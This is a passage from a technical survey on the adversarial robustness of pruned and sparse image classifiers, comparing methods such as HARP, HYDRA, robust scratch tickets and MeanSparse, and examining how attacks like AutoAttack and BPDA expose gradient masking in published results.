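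The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues used an attack that finds the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, which shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows. HARP was the most robust of the top three methods at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. Flying Bird usually led only in a narrow range around the standard 8/255.

The published PGD figures were mostly 2 to 6 points higher than the benchmark's AutoAttack figures at similar sparsity. Flying Bird's paper reported 50.97% for ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, against 46.49% in the benchmark, and TwinRep's reported 49.30%, against 42.93%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of attack, since dense adversarially trained networks also score three or four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Some of it may come from retraining, as Piras and colleagues had trouble reproducing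 several methods, and their results for MAD on CIFAR-10 were about five points below the original ones.

### Comparing pruned networks with dense ones

The benchmark table seems to show HARP losing four points of robust accuracy as soon as it removes any weights, then nothing more between 90% and 99%. This is an odd pattern, and a difference in training may explain it. The four rows below all describe HARP on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

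| Source | Training | Dense | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity | Clean, 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Wressnegger | PGD | 45.30% | – | 45.58% | 80.13% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | TRADES | 49.48% | – | 45.53% | 77.90% |
| Piras and colleagues, benchmark | not stated | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.50% | 83.11% |
| Piras and colleagues, S2AP | TRADES | 49.36% | 49.47% | 42.24% | 80.72% |

The benchmark's dense figure matches the TRADES network in the second row, whose clean accuracy is 81.30%. But the benchmark's pruned networks have about 83% clean accuracy, closer to the dense PGD-trained network's 82.89%. If they came from PGD training, the right dense figure would be 45.30%, and HARP would have lost nothing at any of the three sparsities. The similar clean accuracy doesn't prove that they did, but it is a good reason not to attribute the four-point drop to pruning.

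The last row is easier to interpret because it compares networks with the same type of training. With HARP, robust accuracy does not fall at 90% sparsity and falls seven points at 99%. Zhao and Wressnegger's TRADES network lost four points at 99%, but its clean accuracy fell further. PGD-trained networks start with lower robust accuracy and can lose less, and both types end up at about the same level in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests.

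HYDRA's results in its original paper and in the benchmark also aren't directly comparable. The original paper used 500,000 extra images and the benchmark did not, so the difference between their figures partly reflects the value of the extra data. Judging methods by final accuracy alone can mislead too. At 90% sparsity in the benchmark, Robust-ADMM ends up below HARP, but its accuracy is only 0.7 points below that of its own dense network.

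The S2AP paper lists 36.82% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a dense ResNet-50 from Zhao and Wressnegger, who had measured 28.79% for it under AutoAttack. The paper's ImageNet figures are therefore safer for comparing its own pruned networks with each other than for judging how much pruning reduces robust accuracy.

On this evidence, these methods preserve the robustness that adversarial training produced, with little sign that they add any. Pruned networks sometimes beat their dense versions. HARP with S2AP at 90% sparsity scored a point higher than the dense ResNet-18, and HYDRA raised WRN-28-4's accuracy under PGD on SVHN from 60.1% to 62.8%. In both cases, however, the pruned network had 120 more passes of training than the dense one, and with S2AP that training included AWP.

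Certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, follows a similar pattern. Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA to prune a small convolutional network trained for certification on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Its certified accuracy rose from 45.5% to 47.0% at 90% sparsity and fell to 39.4% at 99%. Removing the smallest weights instead gave 46.9% at 90% sparsity, so HYDRA's choice of weights can't explain the small gain.

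*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) gives an idea of what happens when weights are removed carelessly. A small network trained on MNIST had 91.17% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3. Removing the smallest 80% of its weights and retraining reduced this to 89.59%. Setting a random 80% of the original network's weights to zero without retraining, as a faulty chip might, reduced accuracy under attack to 11.33% and clean accuracy to 11.80%, both close to chance.

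## Robust subnetworks without weight training, and whether sparsity itself helps

HYDRA, HARP and S2AP choose which weights of a trained robust network to keep. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of search on networks with random weights that were never trained. They reported subnetworks nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks, but a later benchmark did not reproduce this on CIFAR-10. This work is part of a longer dispute over whether having fewer weights makes a network harder or easier to attack. The answer depends on how the weights are arranged and what the sparse network is compared with. There is little evidence that sparsity alone gives much protection at the standard perturbation budget.

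### Searching a random network

The search works much like HYDRA's search on a trained network. It gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss under a 7-step PGD attack. HYDRA then fine-tunes the remaining weights, but this search leaves them at their random values. Fu and colleagues call the resulting subnetwork a robust scratch ticket.

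Random weights can be useful without training if the right ones are kept. Suppose a network needs to multiply a signal by 0.6, and it has five parallel connections with random weights of 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. Keeping only the first and fourth gives exactly 0.6. Five connections have 32 possible subsets and twenty have over a million, so a large random network has a good chance of containing a subnetwork close to what training would have produced. The weights don't need to differ in size. Of the four initialisation methods Fu and colleagues tried, the best gives all the weights in a layer the same size and random signs.

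The search for these subnetworks leaves the weights untrained, but it trains one score per weight and runs the same attack at every update as adversarial training does. The paper's description of the subnetworks as robust without any training is therefore true only of the weights. The mask also holds about 8 million bits of information, or roughly a megabyte, because it must specify which 20% of 11 million weights to keep.

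On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 reached 81.73% accuracy on clean images and 50.19% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. A ticket that kept 20% of a randomly initialized ResNet-18's weights was only 2.43 points lower on clean images and 2.08 points lower under PGD. Tickets that kept more than about 60% of the weights did much worse because they were too similar to the full random network, which has near-chance accuracy. The search also failed when it removed whole channels instead of individual weights.

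On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared tickets from two larger networks with a trained ResNet-18 of about the same size:

| Network | Weights | Clean | PGD, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 11.2 million | 50.41% | 25.46% |
| Ticket from a random ResNet-50 | 9.4 million | 46.36% | 21.99% |
| Ticket from a random ResNet-101 | 10.6 million | 54.84% | 26.68% |

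The ResNet-101 ticket outperforms the ResNet-50 ticket, probably because a larger random network has more weights to choose from. The comparison with ResNet-18 makes the tickets look slightly better than they are, since ResNet-18 is a much weaker architecture than the ones they came from. Peng and colleagues' dense ResNet-50 had 30.59% accuracy under 10-step PGD at the same budget.

When Fu and colleagues ran the search on adversarially trained networks, the subnetworks it found were more robust at every sparsity than those from randomly initialized networks. Ordinarily trained networks have almost no robust accuracy, but the search found fairly robust subnetworks in them too, though these did worse than the ones from random networks. This may be because ordinary training makes a network's features too sensitive. Adding a little random noise to the images changed the last convolutional layer's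 features much more in an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 than in an adversarially trained one.

### The failed reproduction

Piras and colleagues included scratch tickets in their benchmark of pruning methods. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the tickets had these accuracies:

| Data and network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.31% | 16.76% | 15.16% |
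| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 26.99% | 23.94% | 14.80% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 34.15% | 31.94% | 25.35% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 43.99% | 41.91% | 41.25% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, every other method in the benchmark had more than 41% robust accuracy. However, Piras and colleagues report trouble reproducing the original CIFAR-10 results, with a discrepancy of around 15 percentage points, and invite submission of the original networks for testing. Their figures therefore don't show that AutoAttack broke the tickets Fu and colleagues found.

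The clean accuracies confirm that the two groups tested tickets of different quality. At 90% sparsity, the benchmark's ResNet-18 ticket classified 60.92% of unaltered images correctly. Fu and colleagues' ticket at the same sparsity had 63.61% accuracy even under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, so its clean accuracy must have been at least that high. The SVHN results also show that the method can work, since the VGG-16 ticket at 99% sparsity was slightly more robust than HYDRA's network, which had 40.30% robust accuracy.

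The original figures are also open to doubt, because some of Fu and colleagues' attacks look weak. Quadrupling the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered the dense ResNet-18's accuracy only from 63.61% to 39.04%, a surprisingly small drop. Their finding that tickets withstand large ℓ2 changes better than dense networks rests on this attack. They did run AutoAttack as well, and reported that a ticket with 5% of a WideResNet-32's weights beat the dense ResNet-18 by 2.51 points, which would put the ticket at about 49%. The true robust accuracy of scratch tickets on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from about 15% to the high forties.

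### Lottery tickets

The name "scratch ticket" refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. It holds that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork, together with its starting weights, a winning ticket.

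To find a winning lottery ticket, researchers train the dense network, remove its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and train again. They can repeat this several times. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 11% are left after ten rounds. Scratch tickets are subnetworks used without the final training.

Adversarial versions of the method use adversarial training to find the subnetwork and to train it afterwards. *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reported tickets with up to 96% of the weights removed that did better under attack than the full network, but it tested them only with FGSM and PGD. Robust Bird, one of the methods in the benchmark, finds its ticket early in training to save computation. At 95% sparsity, its ResNet-18 was only about a percentage point less robust than HARP's under AutoAttack. Repeated rounds of pruning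 seem to add little, since the one adversarial study that compared them with a single round found negligible differences.

Fu and colleagues tested whether a ticket's starting weights matter or only its mask. They adversarially trained their tickets both from the original random weights and from newly drawn ones. At 80% to 95% sparsity, the tickets with new weights were no more robust after training than the untrained original tickets. Training from the original weights usually gave the best results, but the gain over no training was at most 3.52 points. The mask therefore seems to be useful mainly with the weights it was chosen for. At 99% sparsity in the large WideResNet-32, however, tickets with new weights did better after training than the untrained original ticket.

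### Sparsity and capacity

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Guo, Zhang and colleagues argued that moderate sparsity makes a network more robust, while too much makes it more vulnerable. A year later, however, *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues) found that robustness requires more capacity than ordinary accuracy does, and that small networks do worse when trained from scratch than when pruned from a larger one. Later papers have continued to disagree about whether sparsity itself helps.

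The argument for sparsity is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where removing any weight reduces the largest shift in the output that an ℓ∞ attacker can cause. But removing weights also lowers the correct class's margin on the clean image, sometimes by more than it reduces that shift. Mądry and colleagues also argue that a small network may be unable to represent a robust decision boundary.

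The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether it is better to prune a network of a given size from a large network or to train it small, and the evidence favours starting large. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, networks that were sparse from the start did much worse at 99% sparsity than networks pruned with HYDRA. Fu and colleagues likewise found that subnetworks of an adversarially trained dense network were more robust than scratch tickets of the same size, even after the tickets were adversarially trained.

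Most evidence that a pruned network is more robust than its own dense version comes from tests with weaker attacks or from methods that involve extra training. Pruning alone shows little clear benefit in adversarially trained networks tested with AutoAttack, such as those pruned with HARP.

### How compressible layers concentrate sensitivity

The arrangement of the weights matters too. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few large components do most of the work. A list of numbers is compressible in their sense if its k largest entries, ignoring signs, account for nearly all of its total size. They measure what is left over as

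r = ‖θ − θₖ‖ / ‖θ‖,

where θₖ keeps the k largest entries of θ and sets the others to zero. A second number, the spread β, describes how unequal the large entries are, with the k-th largest being (1 − β) times the largest. If size means the sum of absolute values, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have r = 1/7 for k = 2. The first has a spread of 0.8 and the second a spread of 0.

They apply this definition to whole components of a layer. For neuron compressibility, the list contains the sum of the absolute weights in each row of the layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron. For spectral compressibility, it contains the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. If only a few singular values are large, a low-rank matrix could replace the weight matrix with little loss.

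Three layers with four inputs and four outputs illustrate the problem. The squared weights of each layer add up to 4, so the layers have the same overall size:

| Weights | Largest change to one output, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | Largest length of the output change, ℓ2 budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each output copies a different input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One row of (1, 1, 1, 1), the rest zero | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One row of (2, 0, 0, 0), the rest zero | 0.2 | 0.2 |

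The second layer is the easiest to compress to a single neuron. An attacker who raises all four inputs together gets four times the effect that the first layer allows, while changes that cancel out across the inputs have no effect on the second layer. Compression has concentrated the layer's sensitivity in one direction, which a gradient attack will find.

The third layer is just as compressible by rows but also sparse within its one remaining row. This added sparsity halves the layer's sensitivity to the ℓ∞ attack but doesn't change its sensitivity to the ℓ2 attack. Barsbey and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. An ℓ1 penalty, which pushes single weights towards zero, could offset the harm that neuron compressibility did under ℓ∞ attacks, but it did not help against ℓ2 attacks on spectrally compressible networks. Whether sparsity helps can therefore depend on the attack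 and on whether single weights or whole neurons are removed.

For spectral compressibility, their bound on the sensitivity of a layer with h inputs and h outputs is

‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − r) / (1 − β)) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F.

‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a change to its input, and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With the overall size fixed, the bound rises as k gets smaller or the spread gets larger. The bound is 1 for the first layer in the table, which is exact, and 4 for the second, where the true value is 2.

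In a deep network these factors multiply. Three layers that each double a change could enlarge it eight times, provided that the sensitive directions of successive layers line up. The bound L for the whole network includes a correction for how well they do. For two classes and the logistic loss, Barsbey and colleagues show that

average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + ε · L · ‖C‖,

where C contains the weights of the final layer.

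A large upper bound doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. In small networks that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, the bound was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the measured increase in loss was 0.947. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 to be more compressible lowered its accuracy under APGD, although slightly encouraging neuron compressibility first raised it a little. The full AutoAttack gave similar results. The harm persisted after adversarial training and when the network's features were reused for a new task.

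Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, where a single perturbation makes the network misclassify many images. Making all the weights larger also weakened networks against ordinary attacks, but did not make them more vulnerable to universal ones. This difference supports the idea that compressibility creates a few directions in which the network is sensitive regardless of the image.

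These experiments mainly compare unpruned networks that were trained to be more or less compressible. Deleting rows from a trained weight matrix can't increase the maximum amount by which it stretches an input, so the theory does not imply that pruning itself makes a layer more sensitive. In one test, Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained networks, one of which was also trained to be compressible. The compressible network performed much better under heavy pruning, but it was never as robust, at any level of pruning, as the other network was before pruning.

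### Domain-aware pruning

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, report that sparse networks are substantially more robust. Their method is meant for networks that will be used on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as cartoons after training on photographs. It learns a mask over the frozen weights of a trained network and tends to remove weights whose gradients have opposite signs for different kinds of training images. Neither the network nor the mask receives adversarial training.

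They compared a dense ResNet-50 with an 80% sparse version on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Each network was tested both on the kinds of images it had trained on and on a kind it had not seen:

| PGD budget | Familiar images, dense | Familiar images, sparse | New kind, dense | New kind, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.98% | 84.98% | 46.12% | 65.00% |
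| 2/255 | 35.52% | 69.32% | 24.38% | 46.24% |
| 4/255 | 15.67% | 40.67% | 11.69% | 21.85% |
| 8/255 | 5.66% | 12.41% | 4.44% | 4.06% |

The gains are large at small budgets, but at 8/255 both networks do worse than random guessing, which would give about 14% accuracy. PGD ran for only 5 steps at 1/255 and 10 steps at the larger budgets. The other attack was FGSM. At 8/255, the dense network's accuracy on familiar images was 65.12% under FGSM and 5.66% under PGD.

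Gradient masking could explain some of the gain. Learning the mask further lowers the cross-entropy on the training data, which may make the sparse network more confident and its gradients less useful to PGD. Running AutoAttack would be a simple way to check this. Sazdar and colleagues also didn't attack networks pruned by other rules, so even a real gain might come from which weights they kept rather than from sparsity.

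### A certified result in reinforcement learning

A certificate would avoid the problem of weak attacks. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, offer one for reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy chooses actions from what it observes and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The attacker can change each observation by up to ε but can't change the environment itself. The theorem limits how much expected future reward the best possible attack can take away:

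loss of reward ≤ α · c · L · ε.

Here α depends on the size of the rewards and how much future rewards count, c depends on how the policy turns the network's outputs into actions, and L limits the network's sensitivity. L is the product of the norms of each layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so pruning can't raise the bound.

The proof covers policies that choose from a fixed list of actions using softmax, or draw continuous actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. It requires activation functions with bounded slopes and pruning that removes individual weights without changing the others. The guarantee therefore does not extend to further training, which can make the remaining weights larger.

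The abstract's claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust" is stronger than what the theorem proves, because a lower upper bound on the loss does not mean that the actual loss is lower. For example, if a network has one input x and two ReLU units that both compute max(x, 0), and its output is the first unit minus the second, then the output is always zero and no attacker can change it. Removing the second unit's connection to the output leaves max(x, 0), which an attacker can change. This lowers L from 2 to about 1.41 but raises the network's real sensitivity from 0 to 1.

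Pruning can reduce the attacker's effect and still make the network perform worse under attack. In the six-weight example used for HYDRA, keeping the three largest weights reduces the most an attacker can subtract from the sum from 0.92 to 0.75, but it also reduces the clean sum from 1.03 to 0.65, so an attack that used to fail now succeeds. A policy with no weights left would have the best possible bound on the attacker's effect, zero, because it would ignore its observations.

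The bound is also very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800. Total discounted reward can't fall by more than 200 in that case, so the bound is informative only if c · L · ε is below about 0.01.

Pedley and colleagues pruned reinforcement learning policies during training on three simulated walking and running tasks, then tested them with four attacks. At the best sparsity for each task, usually between 30% and 70%, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned policy. The gains were less consistent against an attack that used the policy's own estimates of future reward. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, reward under attack rose at first but collapsed once pruning had removed more than half of the weights.

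## MeanSparse and the removal of small feature variations after training

MeanSparse removes small variations in the values that pass between a network's layers, without changing its weights. It needs no retraining, so anyone can add it to a network that has already been adversarially trained. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *MeanSparse* and added it to some of the most robust networks on RobustBench, setting records under AutoAttack on three datasets. Under a later attack using BPDA, the networks for both CIFAR datasets were slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it.

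### How the operator works

The operator sits just before each activation function. With the weights frozen, Amini and colleagues run the training images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in each channel. From then on, the operator compares every value a with its channel's mean:

MS(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise.

Values close to the mean all become the mean, and other values pass unchanged. The setting α decides how close is close enough.

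Suppose a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and α is 0.25. The operator then replaces everything between 0.5 and 1.5 with 1.0. The table shows five values from this channel, before and after an attacker raises each of them by 0.2:

| Value | Output | Value after attack | Output after attack | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
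| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The operator removes the attacker's changes to two of the values and leaves the changes to two others as they were. It triples the change to the fifth value, 1.4, because that value crosses the edge of the band and jumps. The five changes add up to 1.0, the same total as without the operator.

More generally, if values are spread evenly around the band, raising them all by the same small amount changes the average output by that amount, because the jumps at the edges make up for the flat stretch in the middle. The gradient does not account for the jumps. Its slopes at the five original values are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which predict a total change of only 0.4.

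The flat stretch is also a reason to add the operator after training. The operator has zero gradient for values inside the band, so during training no error signal would pass back through them to earlier layers. The means and standard deviations would also shift as the weights changed.

### The argument for removing small variations

MeanSparse, like DVERGE, is based on the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features. Amini and colleagues suggest that small variations around a channel's mean carry little information the classifier needs but give an attacker many small changes to exploit.

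They connect this idea to sparse penalties, which charge a model for every number that differs from a default. Here the default is the channel mean. For a single value a, the problem is to choose the replacement u that minimises

λ · [1 if u ≠ μ, otherwise 0] + (u − a)² / 2γ,

where λ is the charge for differing from the mean and γ sets how cheaply u can move away from a. Keeping the value costs λ, and replacing it with the mean costs (a − μ)² / 2γ. Replacing it is therefore better whenever

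|a − μ| ≤ √(2λγ).

The paper prints this threshold as (2λγ)², which doesn't follow from its own definition and is probably a misprint.

The form of the operator follows from the penalty, under which the best choice is to replace values near the mean with the mean and leave the rest alone. The link to robustness is intuition, since the derivation doesn't involve an attacker and would produce the same operator even if attackers didn't use small variations. Setting the threshold to ασ is also a practical choice, which lets a single α serve channels with very different ranges. Because the network never trains with the penalty, its weights don't adapt to having fewer distinct values.

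### Choosing α

The same α applies throughout the network, and Amini and colleagues chose it by trying a range of values. If a channel's values follow a normal distribution, one can calculate how much the operator removes:

| α | Share of values replaced | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.35 | 27.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 38.3% | 3.1% |
| 1.00 | 68.3% | 19.9% |
| 2.00 | 95.4% | 73.9% |

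Real channels won't follow this distribution exactly, but the table suggests why clean accuracy hardly changes at small α. The operator replaces many values, but only those already close to the mean. At large α it starts to remove most of the information. If every value equalled its channel mean, the network would produce the same output for every image.

On CIFAR-10, measured robust accuracy rose with α at first and then fell, as expected. On ImageNet, a large ConvNeXt was still improving at α = 0.50, so the best α differs between networks.

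With suitable settings, the operator raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% for WRN-94-16 on CIFAR-10 and from 42.67% to 44.78% for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it raised Swin-L, a vision transformer that computes self-attention within small windows of the image, from 59.56% to 62.12%. The two CIFAR networks lost less than a tenth of a point of clean accuracy. These gains are large for a change that needs no training. The CIFAR-10 gain is about four times what RaWideResNet's new architecture added to the standard WRN-70-16.

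### The original tests for gradient masking

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients, since it sets them to zero for every value inside the band. In the appendix, they try to show that this masking doesn't account for the improvement.

One test used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On an adversarially trained network less robust than the record holders, adding the operator at α = 0.20 raised accuracy under this attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. A lack of gradients can't explain that gain. But Square Attack is weak on this network. Without the operator, accuracy was seven points lower under APGD, at 50.37%, so many of the images that survived Square Attack were already vulnerable to a stronger attack.

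The other test was an adaptive attack based on 50-step PGD. It left 51.56% accuracy without the operator, 53.56% at α = 0.20 and 55.26% at α = 0.35. Amini and colleagues read this as a real gain, but the attack did not use BPDA, the standard remedy for an operator with useless gradients. It was also weaker than ordinary APGD, which lowered the accuracy of the network with MeanSparse to 51.36%. By the lowest figures in the paper, the operator raised this network's accuracy by one percentage point. Since the adaptive attack did worse than a standard one, it is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against an attacker who knew its weak point.

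The paper lists the accuracy of Swin-L with MeanSparse as 61.78% under 50-step PGD, which is odd because it is lower than the 62.12% under AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack. The PGD figure may be a misprint. If it is right, AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples that PGD found.

### The attack with BPDA

BPDA suits this operator well because MeanSparse never moves a value by more than ασ, so the identity function always approximates it closely. In the five-number example, the identity's slope of one correctly predicts a total change of 1.0, whereas the true gradient predicts 0.4.

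RobustBench lists results for both of AutoAttack's APGD attacks combined with BPDA. The column for the original networks gives the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
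| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks end up with lower robust accuracy than they had without MeanSparse. AutoAttack had overestimated the robust accuracy of the MeanSparse versions by 2.2 to 3.1 points, more than the operator had appeared to add. For two of the networks, the loss is about half a point, or roughly 50 of the 10,000 test images, and could partly reflect the extra attack that only the MeanSparse versions faced. The two-point loss for RaWideResNet is harder to explain this way. One possible cause is the jumps at the edges of the band, since an attacker who pushes the right values across them gets a larger effect than in the original network.

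The ℓ2 results support the same conclusion. In the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with the leaderboard's software, WRN-70-16 without MeanSparse ranks first on CIFAR-10, with 84.97% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, and the same network with MeanSparse ranks second. ImageNet may be different, but the gain there of 2.56 points under AutoAttack is about the size of the error that BPDA exposed on CIFAR.

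RobustBench's automatic safeguards did not detect the problem. Its rule against zero gradients doesn't exclude MeanSparse, which blocks only some of a network's gradients. The leaderboard also doesn't mark AutoAttack's results for these networks as possibly unreliable, probably because that warning relies on Square Attack, which was the weaker method here. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which the leaderboard can use to correct such cases.

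### Hard, soft and competitive thresholds

Like the k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA), MeanSparse is deterministic, blocks the gradient for the values it suppresses, and makes the output jump when a value crosses a threshold.

k-WTA disturbs the network more than MeanSparse does. Whether k-WTA keeps a value depends on all the other values in the layer, and at the usual setting it removes nine in ten. MeanSparse compares each value with a fixed band and changes only values that are already close to their replacement, so its jumps are much smaller. This also makes MeanSparse easier to attack with BPDA, because a simple function approximates it closely. Xiao and colleagues knew of no such function for k-WTA.

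The most important difference is that k-WTA interfered with adversarial training, whereas Amini and colleagues added their operator to a network that had already become robust through training with normal gradients. That robustness remained when BPDA removed the gradient masking.

A soft threshold avoids the jumps. Like a hard threshold, it sets small values to zero, but it moves every other value towards zero by the width of the threshold, so the output changes continuously. If MeanSparse used a soft threshold of 0.5 around the mean, the five changes in the example would add up to 0.5 instead of 1.0, and none would be larger than the attacker's own change of 0.2. Unlike a hard threshold, it reduces the effect of a small change, although it also weakens the signal.

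*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) uses soft thresholds inside a network and reports two checks for gradient masking. In the first, the computed gradients agreed with estimates made by changing the input slightly and measuring the output, and the error did not grow with depth. In the second, robust accuracy stayed about the same under BPDA. The first check is more useful. A soft threshold has no jumps that a gradient would fail to capture, so there was little reason to expect BPDA to do better than an ordinary attack.

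### Modules that suppress or amplify channels

Other methods add a small module that learns which features to suppress and is trained together with the network. CAS and CIFS, both from 2021, look for channels that adversarial examples activate wrongly and reduce those activations separately for each image. FSR, from 2023, splits the features into robust and non-robust parts and tries to repair the non-robust part, on the assumption that it still contains useful information. FTA2C refines this approach.

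Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose a module called A3 that can turn features up as well as down. They avoided selecting the top k values because of what had happened to k-WTA. Their module usually sits after the network's last block and works in four steps:

1. Average each channel over the image and multiply the averages by a learned matrix.
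2. Turn the results into a mask with a value near 0 or 1 for each channel. The mask uses Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth version of a random yes-or-no choice.
3. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), where s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ is the total in the masked channels.
4. Multiply the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

If the activations add up to 100 and the masked channels contribute 70, f is about 0.92. The module then shrinks the masked channels to 8% of their size and the others to 92%. If the masked channels contribute only 10, f is 0.52 and the module roughly halves every channel.

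During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the features, with factors of 1 + f and 2 − f. A ranking loss penalises the network unless the attenuated features of the attacked image give a lower cross-entropy than the amplified ones. Another loss pulls the attenuated logits of clean and attacked images together and pushes both away from the amplified logits. Predictions use only the attenuated features. The module adds about 2% to the parameters of a ResNet-18 and less than 0.5% to its computation.

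Gonçalves and colleagues retrained the earlier modules for comparison. These are their results for a ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255:

| Module | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 48.93% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 49.45% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 50.05% | 45.92% |
| FTA2C | 82.35% | 50.88% | 45.42% |
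| A3 | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS improve accuracy under PGD but reduce it under AutoAttack. The reduction occurs in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method that the paper covers, so suppressing channels in this way seems to do more harm than good. A3 improves accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18, by 0.9 to 4.3 points, but for the network in the table its gain is smaller under AutoAttack (3.0 points) than under PGD (9.5 points).

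Another of their experiments shows where those three points come from. They trained the network with A3 and then changed what the module did at prediction time:

| A3 at prediction time | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuates (the normal setting) | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| Switched off | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Removes the masked channels completely | 48.27% | 46.55% |
| Amplifies | 47.81% | 45.92% |

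Switching the module on adds eight points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. So at prediction time, A3 mostly makes PGD less effective. One reason may be that it shrinks the features just before the final layer, which makes the logits smaller and closer together, as bare cosines do in hypersphere embedding. The random noise in the mask may also contribute, since the paper doesn't mention switching it off for predictions. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained with a simple on-or-off mask instead, accuracy fell to 50.10% under PGD but fell less, to 46.83%, under AutoAttack.

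Gonçalves and colleagues also looked for the usual signs of masking. Accuracy under PGD fell as they increased the number of steps and the perturbation budget, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. MeanSparse's networks also resisted Square Attack better than they resisted APGD, so the Square Attack result is not enough to rule out masking. They did not try BPDA or any other attack designed for A3.

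Under the strongest attack in each paper, A3 adds 3.0 points of accuracy to a ResNet-18, and MeanSparse adds 1.6 to 2.6 points to much more robust networks. An attack designed for MeanSparse eliminated its gains on CIFAR. Most of A3's gain would probably remain under an attack designed for A3. With the A3 module switched off, the network is an ordinary ResNet-18, on which AutoAttack is fairly reliable, and it still keeps 2.4 of the 3.0 points. Those 2.4 points come from training with the module and its extra losses, so removing the module after training would lose only 0.6 points.

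However, the baselines used to test A3 are weak. On CIFAR-10, A3 raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained WRN-34-10 from 48.18% to 51.62%, and the same architecture reached 51.41% with TRADES. Both results are below Fakorede and colleagues' baselines for that architecture, which used no module. Differences in training settings could therefore affect accuracy as much as the module does, and it is unclear whether A3 would still help a network that was trained as well as possible without it.

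## Stochastic networks and how they are attacked

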